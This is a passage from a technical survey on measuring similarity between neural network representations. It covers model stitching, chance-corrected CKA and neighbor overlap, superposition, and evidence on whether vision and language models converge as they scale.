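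$$\min_{s}\, L(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r) - L(A).$$

For networks A and C of the first section, the penalty is zero because the map only has to compute $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/2$ from C's hidden activations. In a convolutional network, the stitch usually mixes channels in the same way at every position, so it can't move information between positions.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned it into a general test of whether successful networks learn similar representations. They trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, in several architectures. Joining a pair at any layer added at most about 3 percentage points of error. The early layers of ImageNet networks trained without labels could also replace those of a network trained with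 labels, adding up to about 5 points of error. Results were much worse when the early layers came from an untrained network, especially when the networks were joined at later layers, so the stitching layer wasn't simply learning the task by itself.

Stitching and CKA often disagreed. In a smaller version of the comparison between training with and without labels, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues preferred stitching partly because a loss of accuracy is easier to interpret than a difference between 0.8 and 0.9 on an abstract scale. Stitching can also indicate which of two representations is better. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000, and they took this as evidence that the better-trained layers held a better version of the same representation.

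Later work undermined the inference that compatible representations are similar. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small residual networks, a late layer of the sender could often feed a much earlier layer of the receiver with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch produced a representation that differed from the receiver's usual input but happened to give similar results.

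Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks whose information they controlled. They trained a sender on plain patches of color and a receiver on grayscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on the color patches, assigning each color to a digit class. The combined network reached 100% accuracy at every stitching position, compared with 99% for the receiver alone on its own digits. In another experiment, they cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a stitch trained to make it classify each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on. This also worked, particularly in the later layers, even though the sender and receiver were the same network and the stitch matched each digit with the wrong one.

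Smith and colleagues also tested stitching without a sender. They generated clusters of random points, one per ImageNet class, and passed them through a stitch into an ImageNet receiver. The receiver classified the points with 96.6% accuracy when they entered at the third of six positions and with 100% accuracy at later positions. Accuracy fell when the researchers added noise that blurred the clusters. They conclude that the representations align largely because they are well clustered. The stitch only has to move each cluster to a region that the receiver already assigns to the right class.

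At the last stitching position, only the receiver's final linear classifier is left. The stitch and this classifier together form one linear classifier on the sender's features, known as a probe. Smith and colleagues stitched a ten-class ImageNet sender to a receiver trained on recordings of ten bird species. The accuracy on the ImageNet pictures exceeded the receiver's own accuracy on birdsong (78.0%) only at this position, where it reached 88.4%.

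Clustering explains some stitching successes less well than others. At the first two positions of the ImageNet receiver, random clusters gave less than 5% accuracy, although training the stitch for longer might have helped. Bansal and colleagues could also join networks at early layers, where classes are usually not yet well separated. But the color patches worked at every layer of the digit networks, so a low penalty at an early layer doesn't prove that the networks share information either. An improvement in accuracy also doesn't show that the sender's representation is better, because Smith and colleagues sometimes found higher accuracy in both directions between two networks, and even after stitching a network to itself.

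*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the false matches occur because ordinary stitching doesn't account for which input changes have no effect on each network. It describes training the stitch only on final outputs as too lenient, and matching the receiver's activations at the joint as too strict, because some of those activations don't affect later layers. It proposes training the stitch to match the receiver's activations from the joint up to its next-to-last layer.

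### What unrelated networks score

Even completely unrelated representations can have a high score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate how high for several measures. Suppose that every activation in both tables is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The measured covariance between unit $a$ of the first network and unit $b$ of the second is

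$$C_{ab} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ia}\,y_{ib}.$$

It averages zero, but any one measurement will be somewhat off. If we hold the values $y_{ib}$ fixed, the sum has variance $\sum_i y_{ib}^2$, which is $n-1$ on average. Dividing by $(n-1)^2$ gives $\mathbb{E}[C_{ab}^2] = 1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ pairs of units, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Each term is tiny, but the number of terms grows with the product of the widths, and squaring prevents them from canceling.

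To get CKA, we divide by the norms of the two covariance matrices within the networks. For Gaussian activations of width $d$, the expected square of each norm is $d + d(d+1)/(n-1)$. The ratio of these expectations gives a good approximation to the average score of two unrelated representations:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d + d(d+1)/(n-1)} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With a width of 1,000 and 1,001 inputs, this is 1,000/2,001, or about 0.5. With 10,000 inputs, it is 0.09. CCA does even worse with 1,001 inputs. After centering, the columns can vary in only 1,000 dimensions, and 1,000 random columns span all of them in both networks. Every direction in one network then has a perfect match in the other, so the mean canonical correlation between two tables of noise is exactly 1.

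The chance level of mKNN doesn't depend on width. When the representations are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbors in the first network has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbor in the second. The expected number of shared neighbors is therefore $k^2/(n-1)$, and the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mKNN}] = \frac{k}{n-1}.$$

For the same two tables with $k = 10$, that is 0.01.

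Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave like narrower layers and their chance level for CKA is usually below $d/(n+d)$. Width also inflates the score when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that share half of their variance and have a true CKA of 0.25. If the width grows while the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1. This happens because, with enough independent units, any two different inputs are almost perpendicular in both networks, so the two tables of inner products look alike regardless of what the networks have in common.

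A further inflation comes from the choice of layers. Researchers often don't know which layers should correspond, so they compare all of them and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304. Suppose that chance scores have mean $\mu$ and that each exceeds it by $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures their spread. Among $M$ pairs, the probability that at least one does so is at most $M$ times as large, which leads to

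$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \leq \mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}.$$

This upper limit holds even if the layers aren't independent. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is often smaller. But in Gröger and colleagues' simulations with pure noise, the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so unadjusted scores can rise with model size even if the models aren't converging.

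### Calibration by shuffling

Formulas for the chance level depend on the measure and on how the researcher has prepared the data. Gröger and colleagues estimate it directly instead, by destroying the correspondence between the inputs:

1. Compute the score $s_{\text{obs}}$ with the inputs correctly paired. If the reported result is the best match over all layers, use that as the score.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input in the first network is paired with a random one in the second. Recompute the score, including any search over layers, with the same shuffle for every layer. Repeat this $K$ times.
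3. Sort the observed score together with the $K$ shuffled ones, and let $\tau$ be the value at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ from the bottom. With $K = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale what lies above the threshold, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score (usually 1):

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

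5. Report the p-value as well, which is $(1 + \text{number of shuffled scores} \geq s_{\text{obs}})/(K+1)$.

If the representations are unrelated, the true pairing is equivalent to a random one, so its score has at most a 5% probability of exceeding the threshold. Calibration changes a raw CKA of 0.6 to 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but to 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated comparisons between vision and language models, CKA scores largely stopped rising with model size, while mKNN scores still rose. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the change in CKA to calibrating a maximum over layers.

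A calibrated score of zero means that the true pairing didn't score higher than random pairings often do. The networks may still be similar in a way that the measure ignores, or too weakly to detect with the available inputs. In very wide layers, the threshold for CKA can also be so close to 1 that real similarity can raise the score only slightly above it. Using more inputs or a measure with a lower chance level would help in that case.

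A score above zero shows that the two representations are related, but not that training made them so. Two untrained networks would probably be related as well, because both receive the same images and random weights preserve some of the similarities between the images. Testing whether training created the similarity requires a comparison with untrained networks. The shuffles also assume that the inputs are interchangeable. If several inputs come from the same video, for example, the researcher has to shuffle whole videos or shuffle only within them.

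### Directions that distort CKA

Calibration corrects for chance, but CKA can mislead even with unlimited data. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. If the later layers give these coordinates zero weight, the network behaves as before. If the original representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates and all 1,100 have the same variance, the CKA between the old and new representations is $\sqrt{100/1100}$, or about 0.30. A stitch could discard the noise with no penalty. This thought experiment doesn't show how often trained networks contain so much useless variation.

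The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Suppose two representations share one direction and have 100 others that are unrelated. If the shared direction has 100 times the variance of each of the others, CKA is $100^2/(100^2 + 100) \approx 0.99$, but the mean canonical correlation is only 1/101. A high CKA may therefore come from one dominant property, such as the brightness of the images, even if the later layers mostly use the other directions.

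### The same features in different arrangements

Superposition causes a less artificial version of the first problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider networks that store $n$ features in $m$ units, with $m$ smaller than $n$. If $z$ lists the strengths of the features for an input, the activations are $y = Az$, and each column of $A$ is the direction of one feature. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and a large number of inputs, the CKA between networks $a$ and $b$ is

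$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\langle G_a,\, G_b\rangle}{\lVert G_a\rVert_F\,\lVert G_b\rVert_F}, \qquad G = A^\top A.$$

The entries of $G$ are the overlaps between feature directions, so the score depends on which features' directions overlap, even when both networks store the same features.

In the smallest case, each network stores three features in two units. Both networks give two of the features perpendicular directions and put the remaining one halfway between them. The halfway feature is feature 3 in the first network and feature 2 in the second. In each network, the perpendicular pair has an overlap of 0, and the other two pairs each have an overlap of 0.71. The formula gives a CKA of 0.8, even though both networks store the same features.

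Stronger compression lowers the score much further. If $n$ features are compressed into $m$ units along random directions that are independent in the two networks, the expected CKA is about $m/(m+n)$. With 1,000 features in 100 units, it is 0.09. Two unrelated representations of width 1,000 would get the same score by chance on 10,000 inputs, so we can't tell from the raw score alone whether two networks have the same features or nothing in common.

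If only a few features are active at a time, a suitable decoder can still recover all of them from the compressed activations, a result known as compressed sensing. The required number of units grows roughly as $k\ln(n/k)$, where $k$ is the number of active features. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that CKA can be lower for two networks with identical but strongly compressed features than for two that share only some of their features but compress them less. RSA based on inner products has the same limit as CKA under these assumptions, and predicting one network's activations from the other's by linear regression has a similar problem.

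These results assume that the two networks arrange their features independently. Networks with the same architecture and data might arrange them similarly, and CKA would then fall less. The results also assume that features don't tend to occur together, and Liu and colleagues leave the effect of co-occurrence to future work.

Liu and colleagues propose recovering the features first and comparing those. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, on simulated networks in superposition. Even without access to the true features, the SAEs restored most of the lost similarity as long as the compression wasn't too strong. They then tested DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models. In most comparisons, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

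This fits superposition, but it has another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues trained the SAEs on both models jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features. The SAEs also had twice as many features as the layers had units, and computed those features nonlinearly. Even without superposition, then, the SAE features might have predicted the other model better than a linear map from raw activations. Training each SAE on one model alone, as in the simulations, would be a cleaner test.

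## What networks trained on the same kind of data share

Researchers have changed each of the seed, architecture and objective while keeping the training data roughly the same, mostly in image classifiers. If the data alone determined a network's representations, these changes would make no difference to them.

### Different seeds

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared convolutional networks that differed only in their random seeds, using ResNet and VGG classifiers trained on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-100. For each pair of corresponding layers, they fitted a map from one network's activations to the other's, then measured how well the mapped activations correlated with the other network's actual activations on held-out images. They tried three kinds of map: an unrestricted linear map, a rotation or reflection (the Procrustes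 method), and a permutation that pairs each unit with one unit in the other network.

Agreement between the networks was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. Rotations aligned the networks nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps, so the distances and angles between inputs are largely the same in networks trained from different seeds. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) builds on this regularity by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference inputs, which makes separately trained networks comparable even when their axes point in different directions.

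Permutations did less well but still better than chance. To test whether single units matter, Kapoor and colleagues rotated one network's activations at random and matched the units again. If the original axes had no special meaning, the rotation would make no difference on average. These are the lowest and highest scores across layers for the ImageNet networks:

| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes |
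|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The rotation lowered the scores, which means the seeds share some of their privileged axes. But much of the score remained, so a high permutation score alone doesn't show that single units match. In vision transformers, the rotation made no measurable difference. This fits the symmetry argument from the first section, because the transformer activations came from the residual stream, where no ReLU acts on each unit separately.

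Most of the agreement arises early in training. In the convolutional networks, the Procrustes score came close to its final level within the first pass through the data, well before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues also compared copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. Agreement between the copies peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), although their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion.

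Kapoor and colleagues conclude that input statistics and architecture drive the convergence, not the final solution to the task. A ResNet-50 trained without labels showed the same early rise in agreement, which supports their conclusion. But one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million labeled pictures, enough to learn a lot about the classes, and they didn't measure when during that pass the agreement arose. Training networks on the same pictures with random labels would be a better test. The evidence is clearer for the very first layers, which agree even before training and sometimes agree slightly less after it.

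How similar two networks' representations are also depends on the test images. Kapoor and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy images. For two networks trained from different random seeds, the early layers' representations were about as similar as on ordinary photographs. The later layers' representations were less similar, especially on the sets where accuracy was lowest.

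### Shared dimensions across architectures and objectives

A score for a whole layer doesn't identify which parts of it match. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, scored individual dimensions instead. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then used linear regression to predict each component from the activations of another network, fitting on some of 872 photographs and testing on the rest. If $r_{d,m}$ is the correlation between the predicted and actual values of component $d$ when network $m$ is the predictor, the universality of $d$ is

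$$U_d = \operatorname{median}_m\, r_{d,m}.$$

A component scores near 1 if most of the other networks carry it in some linear form. Chen and Bonner computed the scores within four sets of networks:

| What varies | Networks | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 copies of ResNet-18 | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers | 149,743 |
| Objective | 9 copies of ResNet-50, trained on tasks such as classification and solving jigsaw puzzles | 43,132 |
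| Seed, without training | 20 copies of ResNet-18 | 9,413 |

In all three trained sets, most components scored near 0 and a small minority scored near 1. The proportion of shared components probably understates how much the networks have in common, because it counts every component equally, however little the activations vary along it, and high-variance components were usually more universal. Low-variance components may also be hard to predict from only 872 photographs.

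Chen and Bonner found highly universal components even in the deepest layers, where Kapoor and colleagues found the weakest agreement. The two findings are compatible because a layer can contain a few shared dimensions among many unshared ones, and because Chen and Bonner's regressions could use every sampled layer of the predicting network, not just the corresponding one.

To find out what the shared dimensions encode, Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components from the next-to-last layer of the networks with different objectives. The photographs formed clusters such as people, animals, food and sports when projected onto two dimensions. The distances between photographs correlated at 0.35 with the distances between the meanings of their captions. For the 100 least universal components, the correlation was 0.00. Untrained networks also had universal components, but these mostly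 reflected coarse patterns of light and dark, and their correlation with caption meaning was 0.03. Training therefore adds shared dimensions that relate to the content of the pictures.

Human brains may also share these dimensions. The dimensions most widely shared across networks were also the easiest to predict from the brain activity of eight people looking at the same photographs. A preliminary comparison of four networks trained on different kinds of images, such as faces or places, also found shared dimensions.

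The training objective affects the layers near the output most. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), networks trained with and without labels have very similar intermediate layers but different final layers, where training with labels emphasizes the classes. The same survey reports that convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in their early layers and become more similar in later ones, so the strong agreement between seeds in early layers depends partly on their shared architecture. Training on several tasks at once can also make representations converge, as *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found using seven geometric tasks in a small artificial world of 5,075 city coordinates.

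### Matching and averaging the weights

Researchers have also tried to match the weights of separate training runs. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the units accounts for most of the apparent distance between two runs. If someone reorders one network's units correctly, it should be possible to move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other without the error rising. The height of the rise is the barrier,

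$$B = \max_{0 \leq t \leq 1} \Big[ L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B\big) - (1-t)L(\theta_A) - tL(\theta_B) \Big].$$

Networks A and B from the first section differ only in the order of their hidden units. If we average their weights directly, both hidden units compute $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the input (3, 1) gives (4, 6) instead of (6, 3). If we first swap B's hidden units to match A's order, the averaged network gives the correct output.

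In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues published algorithms that pair units across networks by their weights or activations. The algorithms removed the barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. Transformers need a larger set of transformations because their weights have symmetries beyond reordering units. In 2025, Theus and colleagues also allowed rotations and other invertible maps, and found straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 models.

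A low-error path between two networks is weaker evidence of shared internals than it may seem. Curved low-error paths between separately trained networks are common, and the representation can change along them. For example, we can gradually rotate the hidden axes of network A until each unit carries a mixture, as in network C, while adjusting the next layer to keep the output unchanged.

A straight path after matching is a stricter test, but networks with spare units can pass it too. Suppose two ReLU classifiers each have one hidden layer and no bias terms, and half the hidden units in each have zero weights. We can match each network's active units with the other's idle ones. Averaging the networks then halves every active weight in both layers, so the output is a quarter of the sum of the two original outputs. The averaged network is right on every input that both networks classify correctly,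 even if they use completely different features. Trained networks don't usually leave half their units idle, but the example is a reason for caution when very wide networks pass the test. Comparing the activations of matched units would test more directly whether the networks share features.

### The amount of data and its noise

Two networks may also differ because neither had enough data to determine a representation. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same source. To score their agreement, they found each input's nearest neighbor in one network and checked how that neighbor ranked by closeness in the other. The score is 0 if every rank is equally likely and rises as the ranks become more predictable.

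The simplest case has an exact solution. The networks have two linear layers and learn a target $y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ has $d$ coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Starting from small weights, the hidden layer comes to carry a single direction, which is the network's estimate of $w$. The agreement between two networks then depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between their estimates. With $n$ examples and $\alpha = n/d$ greater than 1,

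$$\rho = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}},$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. For an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.98 with ten examples per coordinate, 0.83 with two, and 0.33 with 1.1. It reaches zero when $n = d$, the point at which the network can only just fit the training data exactly. Near that point, some combinations of coordinates hardly vary in the sample, so fitting them magnifies the noise enormously. Each network has different noise, and their estimates diverge. With fewer examples than coordinates, agreement recovers somewhat as $n$ moves away from $d$.

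Agreement between networks with ReLU units dipped similarly near the point where the number of examples equals the number of weights, but it didn't fall to zero. Umar and Laio then trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, of 100 to 25,000 images each. Agreement in the next-to-last layer again dipped near the point of exact fit, and randomly changing some of the labels lowered agreement. Both networks in each pair started from the same weights, so pairs with different seeds might agree less.

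Umar and Laio also conclude that agreement doesn't track how well networks generalize. In the linear case with $\alpha > 1$, networks trained at different SNRs had the same error on new data but different agreement. This is partly because Umar and Laio measured absolute error. If the noise stays fixed and the signal gets stronger, absolute error stays the same but becomes smaller relative to the signal. Let $e$ be the mean squared error in the estimated weights divided by the mean square of the true ones. Then $e = 1/(\text{SNR}\,(\alpha - 1))$ and the formula above becomes $\rho = 1/(1+e)$, so in this case relative error alone determines agreement.

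Another of their experiments supports the conclusion better. They trained a linear network and a ReLU network on the same data from the linear target. The linear network usually predicted new data more accurately, but a point's neighbors in the ReLU network's representation were a better guide to its neighbors in the linear network's than the reverse. The linear network needs only one direction to do its task, so better predictions don't require a richer representation.

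### The order of training

Training history can also have a lasting effect on a network. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, a small single-author study, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits.

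Mutlu counted a pair as matched in behavior once both networks had at least 97% accuracy and differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Within 10,000 updates of common training, 16 of the 20 pairs met this criterion. Internal difference, measured as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, averaged 0.139 in the matched pairs. In a separate run of five pairs with 50,000 common updates, it was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. That increase is too uncertain to show that the networks kept moving apart, but they clearly didn't converge.

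After 10,000 updates, the networks with the two histories had similar error rates on the test images, about 1.4% and 1.5%, but they disagreed on 2.7% of the images. At least one network must be wrong wherever they disagree, so they could disagree on at most about 2.9%, the sum of their error rates. If all these figures refer to the same images, the networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

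The digits were still about equally easy to identify from both representations. Mutlu trained new linear probes on one layer of each network. With 500 labeled examples per digit, probe accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two training histories. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points, so the difference in arrangement may slightly affect how many examples a probe needs.

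Two further experiments tested possible causes of the trace. It also appeared when the phases contained upright and rotated versions of the same digits (0.162), so it didn't depend on learning different digits in each phase. Replacing ReLU with a version that lets a small part of negative values through reduced the trace from 0.155 to 0.115 after 50,000 updates. This suggests that units stuck at zero help preserve the trace, but the evidence is weak because each experiment used only five pairs.

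The study's main gap is the lack of a baseline for ordinary variation. Mutlu doesn't report this score for two networks with different seeds and the same task order, or for two that start from the same weights and differ only in the order of their early batches. If such pairs also scored around 0.14, the reversed tasks would have no special effect, and any early difference might leave a similar trace. CKA may also understate how differently the networks represent individual digits. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that when the test inputs span many categories, CKA mostly measures agreement about the categories.

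### Many differences at once

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models that varied in architecture, objective and training data. They gave each model 22,248 pictures of objects and recorded which pictures it treated as similar. They then broke each model's similarities into 50 dimensions and gave every picture a value of zero or more on each. To score a dimension's universality, they paired it with one dimension in every other model and averaged how well the pairs matched, after correcting for chance.

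The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical 0.84 when Mahner and colleagues repeated the decomposition on the same model. People then judged what the pictures with the highest values on selected dimensions had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by meaning, sometimes along with appearance. The models' architecture, objective, training data, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions were universal.

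On average, removing one of the least universal dimensions from a model's reconstructed similarities did as much damage as removing a universal one. This weakens the support that Chen and Bonner's finding about high-variance components gives to the idea that networks share their dominant directions. Mahner and colleagues also use a stricter score, which matches each dimension to a single dimension in another network, while Chen and Bonner's regression can combine many dimensions to predict one. A dimension that Mahner and colleagues find in only one model may therefore be a mixture of shared ones.

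The evidence is strongest that networks trained on the same kind of data share the information needed to tell kinds of objects apart. This information recurs across seeds, architectures and objectives, and can still be decoded after different training histories. Many high-variance directions also recur, but the full geometry of a late layer depends much more on the individual network and on the inputs used for the comparison.

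## Whether larger models and different modalities converge

Networks trained on similar images may develop similar representations only because the images are similar. Comparing a network trained only on images with one trained only on text is a harder test, because any similarity must come from something that images and text have in common. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this common source is the world, and models represent it more closely as they become more capable.

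### Images and their captions

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each with its caption. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then computed mKNN, the average overlap between two models' neighbor sets, with ten neighbors per item. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes. Some had learned to classify photographs, some had trained without labels, and some, known as CLIP, had learned to match photographs with captions. The researchers scored each pair of models by its best-matching pair of layers.

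The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. CLIP models agreed most, which is unsurprising because they had learned from captions.

The scores reached only about 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of ten neighbors on average. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real disagreement.

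"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other tasks had representations more similar to one another than those of weaker models. But many of the 78 were trained on synthetic images. If these were mostly the weaker models, differences in training data could explain why their representations varied more.

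### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain as tasks are added, and predicting text from the whole internet involves many tasks. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may settle on different approximations. The third is a bias toward simple solutions. A large network could fit its data in many ways, but networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suppose this tendency grows with size.

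Their experiments don't separate these causes, since the larger models were usually more capable too. The skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained with SGD is a reason for caution about the third cause, because it had only one picture to learn and still never found the simple, symmetric solution.

Huh and colleagues also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealized world. The world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one appearance in pictures and exactly one description in words. A contrastive learner trains to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data and a suitable network, its representation $f$ satisfies

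$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the pair. If two events each have a probability of 0.01 and occur together with a probability of 0.001, ten times as often as by chance, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Replacing every picture with its description doesn't change any of these probabilities. A learner that sees pictures and a learner that reads words therefore arrive at the same table of similarities.

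The argument depends on a one-to-one match between pictures and words. In real data, a red car and a blue car may both have the caption "a car", so a model that reads only the captions can't learn which cars were red. Some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no matching picture. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how closely their representations can align. In a preliminary test, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions to various lengths, and longer captions aligned better with the images.

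### Calibration and larger collections

Some of the models in this experiment had eight times as many activations per layer as there were images, enough to inflate CKA severely. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models and calibrated the scores by shuffling the captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between close neighbors, and found no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models are becoming more similar in which inputs they represent as neighbors, but not in how far apart they place those inputs, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

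Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether those neighbors are really close. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a particular car may be just another vehicle, and two models can agree on it because the set contains nothing more similar. They kept the same 1,024 items but searched for each item's neighbors in much larger collections. When the collection grew to 15 million images with captions, the overlap between DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and a version of OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k = 10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k = 1$.

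An overlap of 0.008 is far above the level expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection of that size. But two identical representations would agree perfectly in a collection of any size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models also kept much higher scores in the larger collections, from 0.35 to 0.62. Some of these pairs would be expected to agree closely, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which have similar designs and training data. DINOv2 and CLIP are a fairer comparison because their training methods differ.

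The overlap between vision and language models remained stable as the collection grew if $k$ was kept at 1% of its size. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration may be agreement about broad categories. In a collection of a million images, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at $k = 10$, but they did when $k$ was 1% of the collection.

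Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer models continued the original trend, using the 1,024 Wikipedia images and 55 language models. When they measured capability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models departed from the line fitted to the older ones, and their alignment with DINOv2 appeared to level off. The trend partly continued when they used text prediction or a test of common sense instead. A model can get better at arithmetic without learning more about what pictures show, so the reasoning tests may be a poor guide to how well it should match a vision model. The researchers scaled up only the language models in this test, though the result was the same for all four sizes of DINOv2.

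Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but leveled off at 100 to 250 words. With long captions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of its level between vision models. RSA, which depends on the rank order of all the distances between inputs, reached only 51 to 58%. The agreement was concentrated in a few directions. RSA was 0.75 with only the three main directions of variation in each model and 0.55 with all of them.

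The remaining directions aren't noise, because six language models ordered the images within each class almost identically when they read the same captions (RSA of 0.94 to 0.98). Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. However, another AI model, Gemini, wrote the captions, and even the longest ones may have left out visual detail, which could still explain part of the gap.

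*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) argues that earlier comparisons mixed up two differences between similarity measures. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs without loops using the smallest total length of connections. After calibration, vision and language models shared more of their trees as they became more capable, just as they shared more of their neighbors. Requiring the lengths of the shared connections to match more closely weakened the agreement and flattened the trend. The paper argues that models converge on relations between inputs at both local and global scales, but much less on distances.

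### Four studies, different criteria

These studies compared many of the same models but reached different conclusions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi et al.) explains the conflict by ordering the criteria from strong to weak. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second.

| What two models must agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The full claim of Huh and colleagues |
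| All distances, up to a common scale | CKA, in Gröger and colleagues |
| The order of all distances | None of the four as a main measure |
| The $k$ nearest neighbors of each input | mKNN, in Huh and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues |
| The connections of the spanning tree | Tree overlap, in You and colleagues |

If two models agree exactly on any of the first three rows, they also agree on every row below it. Neither of the last two rows implies the other, so models can have identical trees but different neighbor sets, or the reverse. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis concerns one of the weakest kinds of agreement, although the hypothesis claims the strongest kind.

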